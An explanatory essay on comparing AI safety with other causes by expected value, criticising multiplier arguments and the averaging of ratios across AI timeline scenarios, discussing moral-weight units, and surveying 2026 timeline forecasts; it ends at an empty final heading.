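# Comparing AI safety with other causes by expected value when AI timelines are uncertain

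## The argument that AI safety is many times better than other causes

Cause prioritisation compares social problems by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. Malaria kills children today, and factory farms keep billions of animals in bad conditions. AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, and most of the harm it addresses has not happened yet. These comparisons come mainly from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities who use evidence and rough calculation to look for the most effective ways to help others. Many people in the movement now think AI safety does far more good per dollar than the alternatives, perhaps a hundred times more.

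One route to that conclusion is the multiplier argument. A multiplier is a statement that one option does so many times as much good per dollar as another. Call the option that somebody recommends B, and the option it would replace A. The argument then runs:

1. In some plausible scenario, B does more than 100 times as much good per dollar as A.
2. In every other scenario B does no harm. At worst it achieves nothing.
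3. The scenario in premise 1 has a probability of more than 1%.
4. So B is the better choice, and money or work should move from A to B.

*Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by AGB, sets out the argument in roughly the following form in order to criticise it. Suppose cause A does 1 unit of good per dollar, while cause B does 150 units per dollar in a scenario that has a 2% probability and nothing otherwise. On average B does 0.02 × 150 = 3 units per dollar, three times as much as A, although it will almost certainly fail. The argument is appealing because a sceptic who wants to keep giving to A apparently has to be more than 99% sure that the scenario is false, and few people would claim that much certainty about the future of AI.

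The practical question is where the next dollar or year of work should go. This question is narrower than which problem is more important, and a person can be quite sure that AI is more important than malaria and still be unsure which should get the next dollar.

### Who has used the argument

AGB had met the argument in two settings, usually with global health as the comparator, in the denominator of the ratio. In one setting, B was work on the long-term future. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small chance of protecting them seems far more valuable than providing a bed net. Masrani (2020) attacked this style of reasoning in a critique of *The case for strong longtermism*, a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. He objected that anyone willing to adjust the numbers could use it to take funding from any charitable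 cause. The four steps partly support his objection, because nothing in them is specific to future people and any cause with a large enough claimed upside can take the place of B.

In the other setting, B was animal welfare. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had estimated how much various animals' experiences matter compared with humans', and many readers drew the surprising conclusion that a chicken's experiences matter roughly as much as a person's. AGB grants that a multiplier above 100 is credible if that is right. But he doubts the underlying assumptions, especially hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter.

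*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares AI safety with other causes in stages. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than the poor of rich countries, so money should go about 20 times as far among them. Picking the best health programmes gives perhaps another factor of five, which makes global health about 100 times as effective as typical work on social issues in the United States. The guide then describes work on AI risk as "plausibly another 100 times more impactful again", which would make it 10,000 times as effective as the typical US work.

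The two figures of 100 rest on very different evidence. The global health figure is based on income data and randomised trials of treatments. The AI figure is based on a funding gap (AI risks receive under 1% of the investment that global health does) and a judgement about the scale of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. 80,000 Hours itself says that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on health or factory farming.

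The cause used as the baseline has also changed. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recounts how 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, moved from global health to factory farming, then to future generations and the risks that threaten them. Global health is now the usual baseline, but it was once the alternative considered better than charity at home.

### The terms of the comparison

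The expected value of an option is the sum of its value in each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 50 chance of a $100 prize has an expected value of $2, so it is a poor buy at $5. The same calculation can justify spending a lot to remove a small risk. The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, so removing a 1% chance of one death is worth about $100,000. The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI and argues that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify economically large action (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). His argument is about how much a society should be willing to spend, and it doesn't settle whether a donor's next dollar does more good on AI than on malaria.

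Deciding where to give the next dollar requires an estimate of marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that dollar would do given what others already spend. A tenth smoke alarm in a house costs as much as the first but adds almost no safety. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) gives an example from within AI. It reconsiders an earlier view that AI safety should take priority over work to make AI good for animals, because a well-controlled AI would probably treat animals well anyway. Even if the chance of that is 80%, a 20% chance of a bad outcome remains, and AI-for-animals work receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness falls roughly in proportion to the money already invested (the piece says "maybe"), the next dollar does more good in the smaller field. That inverse relationship is a guess, and a field can be small because nobody knows what to do in it.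 Still, the calculation shows how the next dollar can do less good when spent on the larger problem.

A cause area is a broad field of charitable or public-interest work, such as AI safety, global health or farmed animal welfare. Knowing that an area matters does not tell a donor which project in it to fund, and cost-effectiveness can vary as much within an area as between areas. In data that 80,000 Hours reproduces, the best global health treatments were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median (the original analysis had errors that inflated the top result, though the best treatments stayed well ahead after correction). Comparing the best project in one area with an average project in another can therefore show a lead of about tenfold even if the areas are equally good. AGB argues that comparisons should also use the same standard of evidence.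 Estimates for animal advocacy are shakier than those for bed nets, so he would compare it with the best global health work on equally shaky evidence, which he puts at 10 or more times the effectiveness of the usual recommended charities. That change alone would shrink a hundredfold lead to tenfold or less.

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Electricity had a similarly broad effect, changing factories, kitchens and hospitals as well as lighting. Many forecasts are about something slightly different, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to learn the wide range of tasks that humans can. AGI and transformative AI may arrive at different times.

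AI timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, including the chance that it never does. People often quote only the median. According to 80,000 Hours, the median estimate for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen since 2020 from 50 years away to five. But a donor needs the rest of the distribution too, because the amount of good a donation does may depend heavily on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend money on AI, therefore distinguishes the probability of a timeline from its leverage, which is the expected impact of a given effort if that timeline is the true one. An early arrival could be quite likely and still leave too little time for a new grant to achieve much.

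Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slower takeoff gives people more time to respond. 80,000 Hours describes a fast version, in which AI systems automate AI research and surpass humans within about a year, and a slower one that depends on manufacturing more chips and takes 10 to 20 years.

Finally, the value of AI safety work and the value of a bed net are correlated, because both depend on when AI arrives and how fast it then advances. A donor who estimates the two values under different assumptions about AI and then divides one by the other gets a ratio that doesn't apply to any possible future.

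### Undercutting and outweighing

People who say AI makes other causes a poor use of money may mean either of two things, and they often switch between them.

Undercutting is the claim that AI makes work on other causes useless, or nearly so. On this view, AI will soon wipe out malaria by itself if it goes well, and a child saved by a bed net will die in the catastrophe if it goes badly. Or the world will change so much that today's plans no longer apply. Outweighing is the claim that AI work is worth more, even if work on malaria or farm animals keeps all of its value.

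The two claims need different evidence. Showing undercutting requires asking, project by project, how soon the work would produce benefits and whether AI could do the same job. Showing outweighing requires estimating what AI safety work achieves. Even if bed nets turned out to be pointless, that would not show that a given piece of safety research works, and research on today's AI systems can become obsolete too.

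A calculation by Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, puts rough sizes on both. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, tried to express the work of one new safety researcher in donations to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommended charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. He also asked what those donations would be worth once AI is in the picture:

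| Scenario during the career | Probability | Share of a donation's value that survives |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | about 3% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

A donation's probability-weighted value is about 74% of its face value. The researcher's work equals about $3.8 million of donations a year before this discount and about $5.1 million after it. Undercutting therefore raises the multiplier by about a third, and the rest comes from outweighing. The inputs are not very reliable. Hazem used a language model to find sources, and he later acknowledged crediting a forecasting group with a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe when its published figure was 25%. He expects other numbers to be wrong too. The structure of the estimate is still useful because it shows that even with a 28.5% chance that AGI arrives within a few years and goes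 well, a health donation keeps most of its value.

### Three questions inside one argument

The multiplier argument gets much of its force from running together three questions that need separate answers.

The arithmetic is valid if A does the same amount of good in every scenario, as in the example with 150 units. The four steps omit this condition. Without it, A may do so much good in the scenarios where B fails that A is better overall, and a person who averages the ratio of B to A can even find a reason to switch between two identical options. AGB accepts that the condition nearly holds in many comparisons, especially between options that rest on the same view of the world, but he doubts that it holds in comparisons between humans and animals.

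Hazem's table suggests that AI timelines change both sides of the ratio, because the early arrival of AI that makes safety work urgent also lowers the value of a saved life in his model. Other causes could become more valuable instead. For example, if AI made biological weapons easier to build, work to keep the ingredients out of reach would be worth more. So the cause being compared with AI safety needs its own estimate in each scenario, and it is not obvious in advance whether its value will rise or fall.

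The simplest way to check the claim that AI safety is many times better than other causes is to count only people alive today. 80,000 Hours notes that cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. At $3,000 per life, the figure it gives for the best health charities, saving that many people would cost $240 billion. AI safety is therefore 100 times as good as those charities if cutting the risk by one percentage point costs $2.4 billion, and only as good if it costs $240 billion. Nobody has measured the actual cost. Hazem's model assumes, based on a suggestion in a forum comment, that each doubling of all research effort so far cuts the risk by 5 to 10%, and he says he had to make the number up.

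The argument also depends on Premise 2, that B does no harm, which is easy to overlook. In the discussion below Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, says that the whole difficulty is making the impact positive, since weak or overstated work distracts people and creates false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If they are even partly right, a very large multiplier is no longer reassuring, because the same high stakes would make bad safety work as harmful as good safety work is valuable.

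Somebody choosing a job also has to consider their own abilities, because the value of a year's work, unlike that of a donated dollar, depends on who provides it. Despite its hundredfold estimates, 80,000 Hours tells readers that an outstanding opening on a lower-ranked problem beats a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem, and that people who already have a skill should usually look for a pressing problem on which to use it.

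## Comparing expected values instead of averaging ratios

A multiplier is a ratio, and a donor who is unsure about the future has to combine its values from several scenarios. Averaging them is the obvious method, and it can give a badly wrong answer. AGB demonstrates this with two options that are identical. Option A does either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, at even odds, and so does option B. The two results are independent, as if somebody tossed a separate coin for each, so there are four equally likely cases:

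| Probability | A | B | B ÷ A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +999 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |
| Average | 500.5 | 500.5 | about 250 | 0 |

E(B/A), the probability-weighted average of the ratio, is about 250, which makes B look 250 times as good as A even though both have the same prospects. E(B−A), the average gain from moving a dollar from A to B, is zero. The results differ because the ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero when neither option does harm. The case where B does better than A adds 250 to the average ratio, while the case where B does worse by just as much barely changes it.

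Every premise of the multiplier argument holds here, because B never does harm and has a 25% chance of being 1,000 times as good as A. A donor who followed the argument would move all their money to B, but the same argument with the options swapped would support moving it all to A.

### The two envelopes problem

AGB's example is closely related to an old puzzle in decision theory. Somebody puts money into one envelope and twice as much into another, then shuffles them. A player takes envelope A and, before opening it, may swap it for envelope B. If A holds x, B holds either 2x or x/2, each with a probability of one half, for an average of 1.25x. Swapping therefore seems to gain 25%, but by the same reasoning a player holding B would seem to gain 25% by swapping it for A.

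Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, separates several arguments that go by this name. In the version that uses ratios, he accepts that the average of B/A is 1.25. The mistake is to treat this as a reason to swap. The choice depends instead on E(B)/E(A), which averages each option before dividing. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, each option is worth $75 on average, so the ratio is 1. This is easy to miss when the amount in A is written as x, because x is $50 when swapping would gain $50 and $100 when swapping would lose $50.

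Some ratios are safe to average. The two envelopes in this example always hold $150 between them, so the player can express each amount as a share of that total. Envelope A then holds either one third or two thirds, as does B, and each share averages one half.

Health economists have had the same problem when estimating the cost-effectiveness of treatments from models with uncertain inputs. One method averages the ratio of cost to effect, and the other divides the average cost by the average effect. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) showed in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* that dividing the averages follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. *Economic evaluation under ambiguity and structural uncertainties* also warns against averaging the ratios from several models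 when analysts are unsure which model is right.

A project's average cost per life saved can be much higher than its cost divided by the average number of lives it saves. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* describes a project with a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2% chance of saving one. If the project costs $1 million, its average cost per life is about $952,000. But it saves 49 lives on average, which is one for every $20,400. The piece suggests reporting value per dollar instead, so that the denominator is constant.

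That remedy doesn't work for comparing two causes, because the denominator is then another uncertain benefit. Subtraction still works. *Net Health Benefits*, another health economics paper, measures a treatment by its health gain minus the smallest gain that would have justified its cost. E(B−A) is a difference of the same kind.

### Why the two calculations disagree

Number the scenarios 1, 2 and so on. Let pᵢ be the probability of scenario i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the good that a dollar does in that scenario when a donor spends it on A or on B. The expected value of B is the sum of every pᵢ × bᵢ. As long as aᵢ isn't zero, bᵢ is the same as aᵢ × (bᵢ/aᵢ), so

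E(B) = p₁a₁(b₁/a₁) + p₂a₂(b₂/a₂) + …

Dividing both sides by E(A), which is p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …, gives

E(B)/E(A) = w₁(b₁/a₁) + w₂(b₂/a₂) + …, where wᵢ = pᵢaᵢ/E(A).

The weights add up to 1, so the true ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in the separate scenarios. Each scenario's weight is proportional to its probability times the good that A does there, whereas E(B/A) weights scenarios by probability alone. Scenarios in which A does little good should therefore get little weight, but they often have the largest ratios. In AGB's example, the case where B is 1,000 times as good has a probability of 25% but a weight of only 0.05%. With the correct weights, the average is 1, as it should be for identical options.

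If the comparator A does the same amount of good in every scenario, each weight equals that scenario's probability. Averaging the ratios is then correct, so the multiplier argument works.

Slightly weaker conditions also work. *When Moments of Ratios are Ratios of Moments* (2001), a statistics paper, points out that the average ratio equals the ratio of averages whenever the ratio is independent of its denominator. Ackermans proves a similar result for a unit that varies but has the same expected value in every scenario. For example, an unpredictable exchange rate might scale the results of A and B up or down together. A's value would be uncertain, but the ratio wouldn't be, so averaging it would introduce no error. AI timelines rarely work like this, because the date AI arrives affects different causes by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

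### A comparison across three timelines

The figures below are illustrative. Transformative AI arrives within 5 years in the short scenario, in 5 to 20 years in the medium one and after more than 20 years in the long one. The example doesn't address how a donor should set the probabilities of these scenarios. It compares AI safety work with a development programme whose benefits take years to appear, such as one that improves schools. That programme achieves little if AI transforms or ends the economy before the pupils grow up. The example also assumes that AI safety work does the most good when AI arrives soon, which Forethought disputes.

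| Scenario | Probability | AI safety, per dollar | Programme, per dollar | AI safety ÷ programme | Programme ÷ AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Long | 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Weighted average | | 28.8 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 8.2 |

The ratio of expected values is 28.8 ÷ 20.2, or 1.43, so AI safety is the better use of the next dollar by a modest margin. Averaging the ratios instead would put AI safety ahead by 20.8 to 1, while averaging the inverted ratios would put the programme ahead by 8.2 to 1.

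Nearly all of the 20.8 comes from the short scenario, which contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20. The correct weight for that scenario is about 1%, against 20% for the medium scenario and 79% for the long one. The programme does hardly any good if timelines are short, so a ratio of 100 in that scenario represents less good than it suggests. Comparing differences leads to the same conclusion. Moving a dollar from the programme to AI safety gains 99 units in the short scenario and 10 in the medium one, and loses 38 in the long one, for an expected gain of 8.6 units.

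The average ratio is also very sensitive to the programme's value in the short scenario, which hardly affects the true ratio. If that value is 0.1 instead of 1, the average ratio jumps from 20.8 to about 201, while the true ratio moves from 1.43 to 1.44. If it is zero, the average ratio is infinite. Someone who believes that imminent AI makes development work pointless can therefore get an enormous multiplier from a loss of less than one unit per dollar.

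Now suppose that AI safety work achieves nothing unless timelines are short. It still does no harm, and it is still 100 times as good as the programme in a scenario with a 20% probability, so it passes the multiplier argument's 1% test with twenty times the required probability. But its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20, slightly less than the programme's 20.2. The 1% test would be right if the programme did as much good in the short scenario as it does on average, but it does about a twentieth as much, so the required probability is about twenty times as high.

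The arithmetic is simpler with a comparator worth 10 units in every scenario. A health programme whose benefits arrive within a year or two might come close to this. The ratios of AI safety's value to the comparator's are then 10, 2 and 0.2. Their average is 2.88, which equals AI safety's expected value of 28.8 divided by 10. This works only when the constant value is in the denominator. Inverting the ratios gives 0.1, 0.5 and 5, and their average of 2.22 wrongly favours the comparator because the denominator is now AI safety's value, which varies between scenarios.

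Averaging ratios doesn't always overstate the relative value of AI safety, because some comparators are also worth more if AI arrives soon. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* gives the example of a campaign to outlaw a farming technology that AI would otherwise use to make factory farms more efficient and worse for the animals. If a comparator is worth 40, 10 and 1 in the three scenarios, the average ratio is 2.1 and the true ratio is 2.3.

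Hazem valued one safety researcher at about $5.1 million of donations a year by averaging a donation's value across his scenarios before dividing by it. If he had made the mistake of dividing within each scenario and averaging the results, he would have gotten about $13.8 million.

### Taking the two values from different scenarios

A donor who avoids averaging ratios can still get a misleading comparison by using values that cover different scenarios. Suppose an essay that assumes short timelines gives AI safety a value of 100 units per dollar, while an evaluation covering all three scenarios gives the programme an average of 20.2. Dividing the first value by the second gives a ratio of about 5 to 1.

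That figure is wrong whatever the donor believes about timelines. A donor who is certain that timelines are short should compare 100 units for AI safety with 1 for the programme, and a donor who holds the probabilities above should compare 28.8 with 20.2. A sceptic can make the opposite error by comparing AI safety's average of 28.8 with the 40 units that the programme achieves if AI arrives late, which makes the programme look 1.4 times as good.

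The error is easy to miss because each figure may be reasonable on its own. Published estimates for health and development programmes often include nothing about AI, so a donor has to work out which future each one is based on.

### Is the choice of unit a deeper problem?

All these calculations use the same unit of good in every scenario. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that some kinds of uncertainty don't allow a common unit.

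Tomasik gives the example of choosing between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from the same temporary pain. On one moral view, each animal counts equally, so helping the elephants is twice as good. On another, an animal's importance is proportional to its number of neurons. Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (he says the estimate is out of date), which makes helping the elephants half as good. If the two views are equally likely, helping the elephants is on average 1.25 times as good as helping the human. But if value is measured relative to helping the elephants instead, helping the human is on average 1.25 times as good as helping the elephants.

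According to Tomasik, this puzzle has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. A person might care only about a particular kind of brain activity, know how much of it a human has, and be unsure whether two elephants have half or twice that amount. If the human counts as 1, the elephants have an expected value of 1.25, so they come first. But a person who is unsure what to care about has two scales, and nothing fixes their relative size. Multiplying every value on one moral view by 1,000 doesn't change that view's rankings, but it can change which option has the higher average across both views. If the neuron-counting view's values are multiplied by 1,000, the human averages 500.5 and the elephants 251, so the human comes first.

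AGB's own reply to the animal welfare multiplier has this problem. He supposes a 50% chance that hedonism is true, in which case global health is worth 1 and animal welfare 500. If hedonism is false, global health is worth 1,000 and animal welfare 1. Global health then has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 250.5. If we instead fix the value of global health at 1 on both views and keep the ratio within each view, animal welfare has the higher expected value, by about 250 to 1. AGB uses his scale because he thinks more is at stake in saving a life if hedonism is false, since the person's wish to live then counts, but no experiment on chickens could show whether 1,000 is the right number.

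Derek Shiller and Michael St Jules reply that much of the uncertainty about animals is factual. Shiller defends Rethink Priorities' estimates on the grounds that the models behind them all assume hedonism and give humans a value of 1. The models differ in how they relate brain size and behaviour to pain, which is a factual question. A pricked finger hurts a person just as much whichever model is right, so human experience can be the fixed unit.

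St Jules (2024) similarly argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that people value their own experiences directly, and would not care less about pain if they learned that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. He compares discovering that animals suffer to discovering that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that the world held more of it, but the value of the water they already knew about would stay the same.

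The choice of unit can determine where money goes. St Jules takes an example from Holden Karnofsky in which a chicken's interests have a 50% chance of counting 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance of counting for nothing. A chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average when value is measured in human units, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens beats one that helps 1,000 people. If value is measured in chicken units instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so the grant that helps people comes out ahead.

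A commenter on St Jules's post objects that his rule leads to predictable switching. Suppose humans and aliens are each unsure whether the other's suffering is half or twice as important as their own. If each side uses its own suffering as the unit, each concludes that the other should have priority. Somebody who doesn't yet know which species they belong to can predict that they will pay to switch once they find out. St Jules accepts this consequence. He replies that humans and aliens know different things about suffering and could trade with each other to avoid the waste.

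The commenter also gives a more ordinary example, in which two people agree that bed nets are equally likely to be twice as good or half as good as deworming pills. One studies bed nets, the other studies deworming, and each ends up preferring the option they didn't study. The standard solution is to start with a view of how much good each option is likely to do in absolute terms. If bed nets then turn out to be unusually good, the chance that deworming is twice as good drops below one half. A donor who knows a lot about bed nets and little about AI safety should do the same, rather than apply a fixed range of multipliers to whatever bed nets turn out to achieve.

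### Factual dates and moral views

Nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, but the date doesn't change how bad it is for a child to die of malaria. A donor can therefore choose one unit, such as a year of healthy life for somebody alive today, and estimate how many of those years a dollar buys in each scenario. The programme's values of 1, 10 and 40 can be read as estimates of this kind. Switching to lives saved, at a fixed number of years per life, would divide every entry by the same number and leave the ratio at 1.43.

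Money is a less reliable unit because, as Ackermans notes, uncertainty about what a dollar is worth to people can change the result of a comparison. If AI made everybody ten times richer, an extra dollar would probably do much less for a person than it does today. The same benefit in dollars would then be worth different amounts to people in different scenarios.

The weighted average also shows which facts the donor needs. A second commenter on St Jules's post derives it for the value of chickens and humans, and points out that it requires only the comparator's relative value across the scenarios, not its absolute value. For the development programme, the donor needs to know that it does 10 times as much good with medium timelines as with short ones, and 40 times as much with long ones. Research can improve those estimates. With moral theories, the corresponding question is how much a human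 life matters on one theory compared with the same life on another, and it is unclear what evidence could answer it.

Moral uncertainty matters again when a comparison includes future people. Suppose that AI safety does 10 units of good per dollar and a health programme does 30 if only people alive today count. If future people count as well, AI safety does 10,000 and the programme still does 30. If each view has a 50% probability and helping a living person has the same value on both, AI safety averages 5,005, about 167 times the programme's 30. If the second view is instead scaled down so that AI safety is worth 10 on it too, the programme is worth 0.03 on that view and about 15 on average, which is 1.5 times AI safety's average of 10.

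One argument supports the scale that favours AI safety. St Jules cites the philosopher Stefan Riedener, who notes that the view on which everyone counts includes all the reasons to help living people and adds others. The simplest assumption is that the shared reasons are equally strong on both views. St Jules is less convinced. Someone may care only about existing people because merely possible people don't have wishes of their own, and in that case the two views may not share any reasons.

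A similar problem arises in judging whether a long future would be good on balance, which depends partly on how suffering weighs against happiness. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a mostly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23. One view values his happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1. A second view holds that his suffering outweighs his happiness tenfold, which could be written as 10 and −100 or as 0.1 and −1. If the two views are equally likely, the expected value of Jim's life is about −40 using the first pair of numbers and +4 using the second, even though both pairs express the same view.

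Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences that matter morally, raise both factual and moral questions. Whether a system has anything like human suffering is largely a factual question, and St Jules would measure that suffering against human experience, as he does for chickens. Deciding how many minds to count is harder. He considers the idea that one brain contains a vast number of overlapping conscious systems, some of which differ by a single neuron, and he regards whether to count them separately as a moral question. On some ways of counting, even a small probability that they count separately could make one whale matter more than all living humans, which he finds absurd. Thousands of nearly identical copies of a program would pose a similar problem.

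A donor can draw up a separate table for each moral view and average only over the timelines within it. If AI safety has the highest expected value in every table, the moral disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the tables favour different causes, one option is to rescale each view so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. This gives a tie between the human and the elephants. Tomasik rejects it as a general rule because a person can bring their own welfare closer to its maximum far more easily than the welfare of every animal on Earth, so the rule would often recommend selfishness. He prefers to treat the views as factions in a parliament, which bargain with one another and split the money between their favoured projects.

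## Setting out timeline and takeoff scenarios

The comparison between AI safety and a school programme used illustrative probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for short, medium and long timelines. A donor can work out their own in four steps:

1. Choose the event whose date matters for the decision.
2. Find or build a probability distribution over that date, including the chance that the event never happens.
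3. Cut the distribution into a few scenarios at dates where the value of the options changes.
4. Estimate the probability of a fast takeoff within each scenario.

The best dates for the scenarios depend on the options being compared. Five and twenty years suit the school programme because few of its pupils will be working after five years and most will be after twenty. Forethought's note on short timelines focuses more on who will be developing AI, and uses 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to be ahead if the date is 2027, but thinks China is about as likely as the United States to lead by 2045. A donor could use more than three scenarios, but each extra one requires another estimate for every cause, and most of those estimates will be guesses.

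### Choosing the event

People who ask when AI will arrive may mean different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Safety work has to succeed before the point of no return, while the school programme keeps its value until the economy changes, which may be well after a company finishes training the system responsible.

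The simplest approach is to put one event in the table and estimate the others as delays from it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). He chose this threshold because most plans need to have their effect before it. The definition is vague, and AI could meet one of its two conditions without the other. But with a more precise milestone, such as the year when AI can replace 99% of remote workers, the donor would still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline they care about.

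The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, uses three narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

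Only TED-AI is close to Ord's threshold. An AI company could automate all its programming while most schools and hospitals carried on much as before.

### What forecasters expect

The group brought its dates forward several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks sooner than expected. By August his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

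Other forecasts are later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
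| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
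| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the demanding definition | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although each comes from nearly 2,000 forecasters on the same site. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of an SAR before 2029, roughly a year after his median for an Automated Coder. His Automated Coder median was about two years earlier than Eli Lifland's that month, so the date depended more on the forecaster than on the milestone. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil also gave very different medians for when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs.

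Forecasts can also depend on different conditions. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Donors need the lower figure because it accounts for a possible slowdown.

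Forecasters can also agree on a trend without knowing what level it must reach for AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple projection in which AI companies' revenue reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, but the organization acknowledges that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts continue to disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that the experts whose estimates fall outside it are wrong. Many of those experts have broad distributions themselves. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes peaks in 2028, but it gives only a 27% chance that AI matches top experts by then and a 10% chance that this takes more than about 25 years. Describing this forecast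 as "four years", its median at the time, would lead most listeners to expect between three and five.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of AI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore 65% of the distribution. The term also affects what to plan for. If AI arrives by 2028, the main companies and technologies will probably be familiar. By 2035, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want.

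Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which matches the 0.2 in the worked example. His median is about 12 years away, so another 30% falls between 5 and 12 years. The medium scenario's 0.4 is that 30% plus 10% for the following eight years, which leaves 0.4 for later dates or no arrival. Ord doesn't publish this exact division, but it fits his median and interval.

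In the worked example, the median falls in the medium scenario. A donor who planned only for that scenario would think AI safety was twice as good as the school programme, instead of 1.43 times as good.

Planning on a single early date can also make people abandon slow projects too readily. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence. If the book is worthless when AI arrives before then, a 1 in 5 chance of that happening reduces its expected value by 20%. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. Someone with Kokotajlo's timelines would discount the book much more heavily, but might still write it if the alternative were several times less useful.

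Uncertainty about timelines doesn't entitle a donor to pick the most convenient date. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to prepare more for advanced AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

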